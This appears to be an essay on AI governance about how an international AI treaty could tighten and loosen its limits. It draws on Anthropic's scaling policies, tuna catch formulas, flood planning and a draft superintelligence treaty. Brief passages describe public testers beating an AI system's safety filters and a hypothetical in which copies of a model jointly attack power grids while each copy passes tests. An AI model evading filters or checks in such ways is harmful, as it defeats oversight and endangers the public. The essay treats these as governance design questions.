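- If Anthropic has a highly capable model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close, it will delay development as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. The promise ends if it loses its lead.
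- If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument, it will match or exceed their precautions, and delay development until it does.
- If one competitor adopts a clearly better safeguard at a cost that Anthropic could match, it will make a significant effort to do as well, but won't necessarily delay anything.

Anthropic can therefore be released from the first promise by having a close competitor, and from the second if even one competitor is careless. The policy links "highly capable" to the AI research threshold that the company declared met in November 2026. But the company would still need evidence about its rivals, and expects that it often won't have enough.

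Anthropic feared that it would pause while less careful developers pressed ahead, but according to the policy, this had not yet happened when it made the change. The naval powers, by contrast, waited until Japan had refused to answer before they loosened their limits. A treaty could require the same wait by letting a party loosen its obligations only after an outsider has exceeded a limit or refused to show that it hasn't.

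### Why loosening needs its own threshold

If the same threshold both tightens and loosens an obligation, small movements around it can switch the obligation on and off. Suppose testers try every month to get forbidden help from an AI model, and its developer must take the model off general sale when more than 5% of attempts succeed. The table compares a single threshold at 5% with a rule that restricts the model above 5% and releases it only below 4%.

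| Month | Successful attempts | One threshold | Two thresholds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.6% | On sale | On sale |
| 2 | 5.2% | Restricted | Restricted |
| 3 | 4.9% | On sale | Restricted |
| 4 | 5.3% | Restricted | Restricted |
| 5 | 4.8% | On sale | Restricted |
| 6 | 5.1% | Restricted | Restricted |
| 7 | 4.7% | On sale | Restricted |
| 8 | 4.4% | On sale | Restricted |
| 9 | 3.9% | On sale | On sale |
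| 10 | 3.6% | On sale | On sale |

With one threshold, the model's status changes six times in ten months. With two, it changes twice.

Chance alone could produce the early movements. If the true rate is 5% and testers make 1,000 attempts, the result will typically be off by about 0.7 percentage points (√(0.05 × 0.95 ÷ 1,000)). Every reading in the first seven months is within that distance of 5%, so the single threshold would take the model on and off the market in response to noise. A result below 4% is better evidence of improvement, because it would occur only about 6% of the time if the true rate were still 5%.

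But the second threshold also keeps the model off the market for seven months instead of three, and a wider gap between the thresholds would keep it off longer. Negotiators could choose the gap by estimating how noisy the test is and how much each switch costs. Minute 323 has a similar gap. Mexico starts saving water when the forecast for Lake Mead falls to 1,090 feet but can't recover it until the forecast reaches 1,110 feet.

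A gap between the thresholds for tightening and loosening obligations makes sense when switching is expensive, when measurements are noisy, or when a mistake in one direction is harder to undo than a mistake in the other. All three are likely with AI, particularly if loosening lets a developer publish a model's weights, because nobody can recall the copies. High stakes alone don't justify a gap; if even a 2% success rate would be too dangerous, the parties should lower both thresholds.

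### Loosening when capability doesn't fall

An obligation triggered by a low reservoir can end when the reservoir refills, but AI capability rarely falls, because developers keep the weights of their old models and train better ones. If an obligation started when a model could help design a virus and ended when no model could, it would probably never end. Better tests sometimes show that an earlier score was too high, but correcting that mistake doesn't mean the danger has passed.

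Loosening therefore has to depend on some other indicator, most obviously proven safeguards. Anthropic's May 2025 policy took this approach for individual models. If a model needed stronger protection against misuse and no interim measure was adequate, the company would replace it with a less capable model until the protection was ready. The company also had to reapprove the safeguards at least once a year, so the loosening was not permanent.

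The company applied the same idea in November 2026. It held back a new model because its filters for dangerous requests were not good enough for a model that capable. Johnson (2026) reports in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* that researchers would have six weeks to strengthen the safeguards, and that Amodei might extend the delay if their progress by January was unsatisfactory. Tying the release to safeguards as well as a date is sensible. But the company loses money while it waits, and Amodei, who runs it, decides what counts as satisfactory. A treaty would therefore need a published standard and someone other than the developer to apply it.

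That standard would be hard to write. Finke describes an experiment in which paid testers spent about 3,000 hours trying to get past an AI system's filters, and none of them succeeded on every test question. But when the developers opened a challenge to the public, several people completed the whole challenge within five days.

Failed attacks put only an upper limit on the risk. If 3,000 independent attempts all fail, the true success rate could still be as high as about 0.1%, or 1,000 successes in a million attempts, at the usual 95% confidence level. Real attackers also learn from each other, so one success can quickly become many. After loosening a rule, governments would have to keep testing and keep a threshold for tightening it again.

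### How a fixed compute cap loosens by itself

Finke's cap limits the computing power used to train a model, but researchers keep finding ways to get more out of the same amount. If better algorithms make training g times as efficient each year, then after t years a cap of C operations allows a model that would have taken C × gᵗ operations to train at the start.

In its 2025 policy, Anthropic put g at about 2.8, based on data up to 2024, which is the same rate as Epoch AI's halving every eight months. Suppose a cap stayed at 10²⁵ operations, the European Union's threshold for systemic risk, for the five years of Finke's first stage. At that rate, developers could by the end do within the cap what would have taken about 1.7 × 10²⁷ operations at the start, or 172 times as much (2.8⁵).

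Improvements made after the main training, such as better tools and prompts, come on top of this. Anthropic informally estimated them at another factor of three a year. Together, the two would make the same amount of compute 8.4 times as effective each year, or about 42,000 times as effective after five years.

A cap might slow algorithmic progress, because researchers need computing power to discover better algorithms. If the cap halved the pace, the five-year gain would still be about 13-fold. Progress could also be faster than the 2024 figure, because AI now does part of the research.

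To keep the cap equally strict, the parties would have to cut it by about 64% a year. After five years the cap would be 5.8 × 10²² operations, less than a fifth of what OpenAI used to train GPT-3 in 2020, and inspectors would have many more small developers to watch.

Finke recognises that a cap would not stop progress. Because progress would continue, the agreement would in effect loosen during the five years the organisation is supposed to spend working out when the parties can safely loosen it. Negotiators could instead make the cap fall on a schedule and let proven safeguards slow or stop the decline. Developers would then have to show that their safeguards work to keep the cap constant, whereas Finke's proposal keeps it constant without that condition.

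### The case for limits that only tighten

Some governments might prefer a ratchet with no exceptions because it would protect the agreement from lobbying. Finke expects companies to work hard to meet any condition for loosening, whether or not they fulfill its purpose, and a ratchet gives them no condition to meet. A ratchet also suits irreversible harms. If a loosened rule let someone build and release a new virus, tightening the rule again would not undo the release.

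How much harm a ratchet does depends on how good the first limits are. A limit that is too strict holds back useful models along with dangerous ones, and Amodei rejects a general pause partly because of what AI could do for medicine, science and poverty reduction. Negotiators will also make mistakes, as Anthropic did with its early threshold for self-copying, and a ratchet would keep those mistakes in place. Knowing this, governments might set weak limits at the start or refuse to join, as West Germany and Italy hesitated over a permanent promise on nuclear weapons.

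Lobbyists can also oppose loosening. Finke notes that somebody may fight to keep restrictions after AI has become safe enough to do without them. For example, a company that already had permission to train large models could gain from rules that kept newcomers out.

A ratchet is also less permanent than it sounds, because the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties lets the parties end any treaty if they all consent, even one with no termination clause. In practice, a ratchet gives every party a veto over loosening. That is sensible for permission to publish the weights of a dangerous model, where a mistake can't be undone. It is too strict for a limit on training or sales, which the parties could relax a little, watch the effects for a few months and tighten again.

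The parties to the Montreal Protocol kept their ban on CFCs but exempted asthma inhalers until manufacturers had a substitute. An AI agreement could similarly let an approved laboratory use a restricted model for vaccine research without loosening the general limit. Exemptions can spread widely, as they did for methyl bromide, so each one should expire unless the parties renew it.

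## How can scheduled reviews and event triggers be combined?

An agreement can use scheduled reviews to deal with expected changes and event triggers to deal with unexpected ones. The governments that manage southern bluefin tuna have done this since 2011. They use a formula to set the total catch every three years, and scientists check every year whether something has happened that the formula wasn't built to handle. If so, the scientists can advise the governments to depart from the formula.

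### The formula for southern bluefin tuna

Southern bluefin tuna sell for high prices as sashimi. The Commission for the Conservation of Southern Bluefin Tuna (CCSBT) sets catch limits for its eight members, including Japan, Australia and Indonesia. In 2009 its scientists estimated that the spawning stock was about 5% of its unfished size, or less. The members disagreed about how to assess the stock and had no agreed way to turn scientific advice into a catch limit, which CCSBT describes as a breakdown in decision-making.

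That October the members cut the limit from 11,810 tonnes to 9,449 and promised to adopt a formula. They also agreed on a default if they didn't, which was a further cut to between 5,000 and 6,000 tonnes, according to the New Zealand Ministry of Fisheries' *Management options for the southern bluefin tuna (STN 1) fishery*. Under the CCSBT resolution, members could avoid this default only by setting a limit based on a new stock assessment. They missed their 2010 target for finishing the formula but adopted one in 2011, just before the default would have applied. The prospect of the further cut probably helped, though the members also had advice that the stock might collapse.

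The current version, the Cape Town Procedure of 2019, uses three kinds of data. The first is an estimate of the number of young fish. Scientists take a tiny piece of tissue from live two-year-olds, release them, and a year later look for the same DNA among fish that boats have caught. In 2017 they sampled 6,480 live fish and later 11,932 caught ones, and found 67 matches. If the caught fish were a fair sample, there were about 6,480 × 11,932 ÷ 67, or 1.15 million, two-year-olds. The second is the number of parent-offspring and half-sibling pairs among sampled fish, which scientists use to estimate the number of adults, because close relatives turn up more often when there are fewer parents. The third is the catch rate of Japanese boats that fish with long lines of baited hooks.

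Each kind of data can raise the catch limit, lower it or leave it unchanged. If the number of two-year-old fish averages between 1 million and 2.6 million over five years, it has no effect on the limit. Below 1 million, the formula multiplies the limit by (average ÷ 1 million)^1.5. Above 2.6 million, it multiplies the limit by (average ÷ 2.6 million)^0.25. An average 20% below the lower bound therefore calls for a 28% cut, while an average 20% above the upper bound allows a rise of only 5%.

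The procedure then caps any change at 3,000 tonnes, which protects fishing companies from sudden swings. But the 2026 limit is 20,647 tonnes, so a 28% cut would be about 5,900 tonnes and the cap would allow only half of it. A formula like this needs a way to exceed the cap in an emergency.

Before the members adopted a formula, their scientists tested many candidates on a set of computer models of the fishery. The models made different assumptions, for example about the size of the stock and the amount of illegal fishing, and ranged from pessimistic to optimistic (Hillary, Preece and colleagues, 2015, *A scientific alternative to moratoria for rebuilding depleted international tuna stocks*). Each candidate set the catch in every model. The members didn't have to agree on which model was right, because they could pick a formula that did acceptably in most of them. The target for the Cape Town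 Procedure was an even chance of bringing the stock's breeding capacity back to 30% of its unfished level by 2035.

Each year, scientists check whether the data, the fish or the fishery have moved outside the conditions of those tests. One example of an "exceptional circumstance" in CCSBT's *Metarules for the Cape Town Procedure* is a reading outside the range that covered 95% of the simulations. If they find one, the scientists judge how serious it is. If the catch might be too high, they treat the formula's figure as an upper bound and recommend a lower one. The metarules forbid "tinkering", so nobody can use the check to raise the catch slightly. Scientists also carry out a full stock assessment every three years and review the formula every six.

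ICCAT (2023), the commission that manages Atlantic tunas, has adopted much the same arrangement for Atlantic bluefin. Its members must adopt the figure the formula produces unless their scientists find exceptional circumstances.

### Did the formula rebuild the stock?

| Year | Breeding capacity, as a share of the unfished level | Catch limit that year (tonnes) |
|---|---|---|
| 2009 | 10% | 11,810 |
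| 2020 | 20% | 17,647 |
| 2023 | 23% | 17,647 |
| 2026 | 28% | 20,647 |

The 10% for 2009 comes from a later assessment, which used a different measure from the one behind the 5% that scientists reported at the time. The 2026 figure plausibly lies between 21% and 37%. Even so, the stock has clearly grown while the limit has risen, and CCSBT now expects the stock to reach the 30% target by 2028, seven years early.

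The formula wasn't the only thing that helped the stock. The members had made their 20% cut before the formula existed, and by 2010 aerial surveys were already finding more young fish. Cheating had also been a serious problem. In 2009 TRAFFIC, which monitors trade in wildlife, quoted an estimate that one member had exceeded its quota by some 200,000 tonnes over 20 years, an average of 10,000 tonnes a year, which is more than the entire legal catch in 2010. Ending fraud on that scale would have helped the stock under almost any rule.

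Pacific bluefin, a related species, recovered without a formula. Pew Charitable Trusts' *Pacific Bluefin* (2026) reports that the stock had fallen to about 2% of its historic level before governments agreed on a rebuilding plan in 2017. By 2022 it had reached 22%, beating a target of 20% by 2034. Pew campaigns for formulas like the southern bluefin one, so its report of a recovery without one is fairly good evidence that catch cuts were the main cause. But those governments had spent years failing to agree on large enough cuts, and a formula might have shortened the delay.

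A formula doesn't end the bargaining either. In 2025 the southern bluefin members still argued about how to share the catch, according to Mongabay's *Indonesia falls short in bid to increase its share of southern bluefin* (2025), but the total was no longer contentious.

The yearly check has a less impressive record. In 2012 an aerial survey found very few young fish, but the scientists left the catch unchanged because the formula had worked in simulations that included poor years. CCSBT's account of the old formula mentions other declarations of exceptional circumstances, which led to new research or work on a new formula but never to a different catch.

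In CCSBT's *Chairman's report of the Thirtieth Meeting of the Extended Scientific Committee* (2025), the scientists declared an exceptional circumstance because budget cuts had altered the count of young fish. They still recommended the largest increase the formula allows, an extra 3,000 tonnes a year from 2027 to 2029. In *Evaluation of exceptional circumstances*, Preece, Davies and Hillary (2025) had doubts about the data behind that increase. The increase came mainly from the Japanese catch rate, which had risen above every earlier value back to 1969, although the stock was at only about a quarter of its unfished level. Japanese boats now fish in fewer places, and the statistical model was filling in high catch rates for squares of ocean where nobody had fished. Preece and colleagues wanted a further review of the catch-rate index, but they didn't recommend a different catch either.

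The next year's reading was so high that the scientists declared exceptional circumstances again. According to CCSBT, they judged the risk to be low because the trend was upward, and they kept the increase. This was probably reasonable, since the 2026 assessment found a larger stock. But an implausibly good reading can mean that the indicator is broken, and the check has not yet been tested by a really bad surprise. Its main achievement so far is that someone has to look for problems every year and write them down.

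### Dates and triggers in Anthropic's policy

Anthropic has also combined dates with triggers, in two different ways. Under its 2025 policy, it had to consider a full assessment of a model if the model's *effective compute*, meaning training compute adjusted for better methods, was at least four times that of the last model it had fully assessed. It also had to consider one after six months' worth of fine-tuning and similar improvements. The company used calendar time for these improvements because it had no good way to measure them, which shows that a date can substitute for an indicator that doesn't exist yet.

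The two conditions also complemented each other, because the speed of progress determined which came first. The company's example of normal progress was ninefold growth per year. At that rate, a fourfold rise takes about seven and a half months, so the six-month limit comes first. If progress is twice as fast, the same rise takes less than four months, so the compute trigger comes first.

The original 2023 policy required tests every three months. Anthropic doubled the interval in 2024 because short deadlines led to rushed testing. Frequent reviews are a burden even inside one company, and they would be a greater burden in an agreement that required several governments to prepare for each one.

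The 2026 policy replaced the timetable for testing with one for reporting. Anthropic must publish a Risk Report every three to six months, covering its models as they stood no more than 30 days before publication. It must also publish a separate analysis when it releases a model significantly more capable than any whose risks it has already publicly analysed. For a model it uses only internally, it must publish the analysis within 30 days of determining that the model could pose significantly greater risks of certain kinds, such as faster automated research.

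With this arrangement, outsiders shouldn't have to wait half a year to read about a big advance. But Anthropic makes the judgement that starts the 30 days, and the policy sets no deadline for making it. The extra analysis also doesn't by itself require stronger safeguards. A treaty could copy the timing, but it would need to have someone other than the developer decide when the 30 days start, and to require more than publication.

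### The draft treaty on superintelligence

Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American group that expects superintelligence built with current methods to cause human extinction, have drafted an agreement with much stricter limits. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) would ban any training run above 10²⁴ operations, a tenth of the European Union's threshold for systemic risk. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need approval and monitoring. Nobody could keep more than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips (about $500,000 worth in 2025), or the equivalent, outside a monitored facility.

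The proposed ban would have stopped some well-known models, such as DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model that took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations to train. People could keep using existing models, but developers couldn't train new ones on that scale. Scher and colleagues chose a low limit because nobody knows how much training would produce a dangerous model, and they think setting it too high would be far worse than setting it too low.

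They also expect the limit to need changing as algorithms improve, so they leave the main decisions to a small Executive Council, which would start with just the United States and China. They argue that an agreement can respond faster when fewer parties have to approve a change. If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies' *Article XIV*, from a version of the treaty on the website of a 2025 book by two of MIRI's leaders, has different procedures for different kinds of change:

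- The treaty's technical secretariat can change definitions and methods with a majority vote of the Executive Council.
- An amendment to the treaty's main text needs support from a third of the parties to be considered, and then every party's acceptance.
- If the council recommends a proposed amendment to everyone, it passes unless a party rejects it within 90 days.
- A conference reviews the treaty after three years and every three years after that.

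The 90-day route still gives every government a veto, but a government has to use it openly and before the deadline. This improves on a consensus meeting, where a few delegations can stall until the meeting ends. The council's own route could be even faster. But if the same majority rule applied to a council of only the United States and China, both would have to agree, so either could block a stricter limit.

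The draft doesn't require the council to act when algorithms improve. At the rate in Anthropic's 2025 policy, developers could get about 22 times as much out of the same compute by the first review conference (2.8³). The council could lower the limit long before then, but it could easily fail to do so. A rule closer to the tuna formula would lower the limit each year in line with measured progress unless the council voted otherwise.

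### Planning the next step in advance

*Dynamic adaptive policy pathways* (2013), by the Dutch water researcher Marjolijn Haasnoot and three colleagues, describes a method flood planners can use to decide early what to do later. Planners first ask under what conditions each measure would stop working. For example, a dyke might be high enough until the sea has risen by half a metre. Planners then draw a diagram, similar to a metro map, of which measures could follow, and mark which early choices would rule out later ones.

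The plan also lists indicators, called *signposts*, and triggers for starting the next step. A trigger has to come well before the current measure fails, because the next measure takes time to build. London's Thames Barrier began operating in 1982, nearly thirty years after the 1953 flood that prompted it. If the next measure took as long, planners who waited until the barrier was inadequate would be decades late.

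The Environment Agency's Thames Estuary 2100 plan, which the British government approved in 2012, takes a similar approach and influenced the academic method. It tracks ten indicators, including sea level, the condition of the defences and how often the Thames Barrier closes. The agency checks them about every five years and revises the whole plan about every ten. In the 2023 revision, it brought forward the date for raising the defences upstream of the barrier from 2065 to 2050. It also expects a decision by 2040 on how to protect London after about 2070.

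The Thames Barrier shows why indicator readings need interpretation. Engineers think it can reliably manage at most about 50 closures a year, and it closed 50 times in the winter of 2013–14. However, 41 of those closures were to relieve river flooding after exceptional rain, so they were little evidence of sea level rise. The total alone would have suggested that London needed a new barrier soon.

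The Thames plan suggests that planners can revise a long schedule without starting again. It is weak evidence that an AI treaty could do the same, because a single national agency runs the plan, the sea rises slowly and the hardest choice is still years away. Negotiators on AI could still copy its practice of preparing several next steps in advance. They can't know which restriction a future model will call for, but they could write three or four before they are under time pressure and choose among them later.

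### An illustrative agreement on AI

Suppose the countries with leading AI developers agreed on these rules, with numbers that are only examples.

| Part | Rule |
|---|---|
| Backstop date | The parties hold a full review every 1 March |
| Trigger | An approved test team finds that a model has a listed dangerous capability, or a developer refuses the test |
| Temporary consequence | Within 7 days, and for 90 days: no new users, no use of the model to build other models, tighter security |
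| Confirmation | A second team, using a different setup, reports by day 45 |
| Decision | By day 90 the parties choose one of several restrictions written in advance, or lift the temporary one |
| No decision | The temporary restriction continues, 90 days at a time, until the parties decide or the developer's safeguards pass a test |
| Review of the triggers | Every March, and whenever test results fall outside the range that forecasters published in advance |

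The temporary restriction starts without a vote. If the second team finds that the model lacks the capability, the restriction ends at once, again without a vote. Governments vote only on the lasting response, once they have two sets of results.

If the parties disagree and miss the deadline, the temporary restriction stays in place, unlike the krill fishery's rule for spreading out the catch. A government whose own companies are behind could therefore stall to hold back a rival's model. To give the developer a way out that doesn't depend on the parties, the restriction also ends when the developer's safeguards pass.

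The last row is based on the tuna scientists' yearly check, which looks for surprising results as well as dangerous ones. Each March, forecasters would predict a range for each of the main measures of AI over the following year. A result well outside that range, in either direction, would bring the review forward. Such a result might mean that progress had sped up, or that a test had stopped working.

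### A jump, a false alarm and a danger nobody listed

The first case is a sudden jump in capability. A developer finishes training a new model on 1 June, three months after the yearly review. The first team tests it by 15 June and finds a listed capability, so the restriction starts on 22 June. The second team confirms the finding by 6 August, and the parties have until 20 September to choose a lasting response. With only a yearly review, the parties wouldn't have looked at the model until the following March, and even a consequence agreed in advance might not have started until May, eleven months after training ended.

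The weak point is the 90-day deadline. No treaty negotiation described so far moved that fast, so the parties would probably miss it if they had to invent a response. They would have a better chance if they only had to choose from a list. If a model advanced beyond anything the list covered, they would still have to negotiate, but the restriction would stay in force while they did.

Now suppose the first team made a mistake. The second team finds nothing, and the restriction ends on 6 August without a vote. The developer has lost about six weeks, roughly as long as a record on Epoch's index lasted in the year to June 2026. That delay would hurt the developer commercially, and companies would complain.

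The parties could avoid needless delays by waiting for both results before restricting anything, but every genuine danger would then go unrestricted for 45 days longer. If one in four alarms is genuine, acting at once is better when a day of exposure to a real danger does more than three times as much harm as a day of needless delay. Exposure to a model that could help someone make a virus would easily do that much harm. If a capability's main effect would be more spam, the parties should wait for the second result.

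The hardest case is a danger that nobody put on the list. For example, thousands of copies of a permitted model might be able to break into power grids by working together, although one copy on its own passes every test. No trigger would fire, so the parties might not look into the problem until the next March review, up to a year later. An incident might alert them sooner, as might the forecasters' check if somebody happens to be measuring something related, much as air samples exposed the illegal CFC-11.

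Even then, the parties would have no matching restriction to apply. They could give themselves a general power to impose a 90-day restriction by majority vote for "any other capability of comparable danger". Like the vague criteria for health emergencies, this power would cover unforeseen dangers, but an AI body would probably act as late as WHO did. A combined design shortens the wait to address such dangers, but handles them much less well than the dangers on its list.

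### Objections to a combined design

An agreement with this many parts is harder to negotiate and explain than a single date or number. The tuna formula has 18 fixed settings, and few ministers could explain them all. The members accepted it partly because they could see how it performed in simulation. No model of AI progress is as reliable as the tuna scientists' models of fish, but negotiators could test each trigger against the AI models released in the past few years, counting how often it would have fired and how often that would have been useful. This would catch the worst design mistakes, except those that matter only for capabilities no AI model has yet shown.

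Complexity also makes an agreement depend on its data. In 2024 the tuna commission's members cut funding for their count of young fish, and Preece and colleagues warned that if the cut lasts, the commission will need to develop and test a new formula. A government that disliked an AI trigger could similarly weaken it by cutting the testers' budget, without changing the rule. The parties would do better to fund testing for several years at a time, perhaps with a levy on large developers.

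An extra step gives states another chance to block action if it needs a decision, but a step that happens by default can reduce the number of vetoes. CCSBT's members decide unanimously, and they still changed the catch limit on schedule because they already had a proposed number. In the AI example, a government can vote against a lasting restriction or a new trigger, but it cannot vote on whether the temporary restriction starts. It could still keep the testers out, so a refusal counts as reaching the trigger.

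Perhaps the most worrying objection is that governments and companies will treat an unreached trigger as proof of safety. A company could truthfully advertise that its model had reached no trigger, even if nobody had tested it for the relevant capability. The tuna rules partly address this by requiring the scientists to report that they looked for exceptional circumstances, even when they found none.

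The tuna formula treats missing data less strictly. It gives no weight to a year without a count of young fish, so the average relies on older counts. This is tolerable when one year of a five-year average is missing, but with AI, the missing result could be the strongest model's. The parties could require a yearly list of which models the teams had and hadn't tested, and what they had tested for. A model that went untested for more than, say, 60 days would then face the same temporary restriction as one that had failed.
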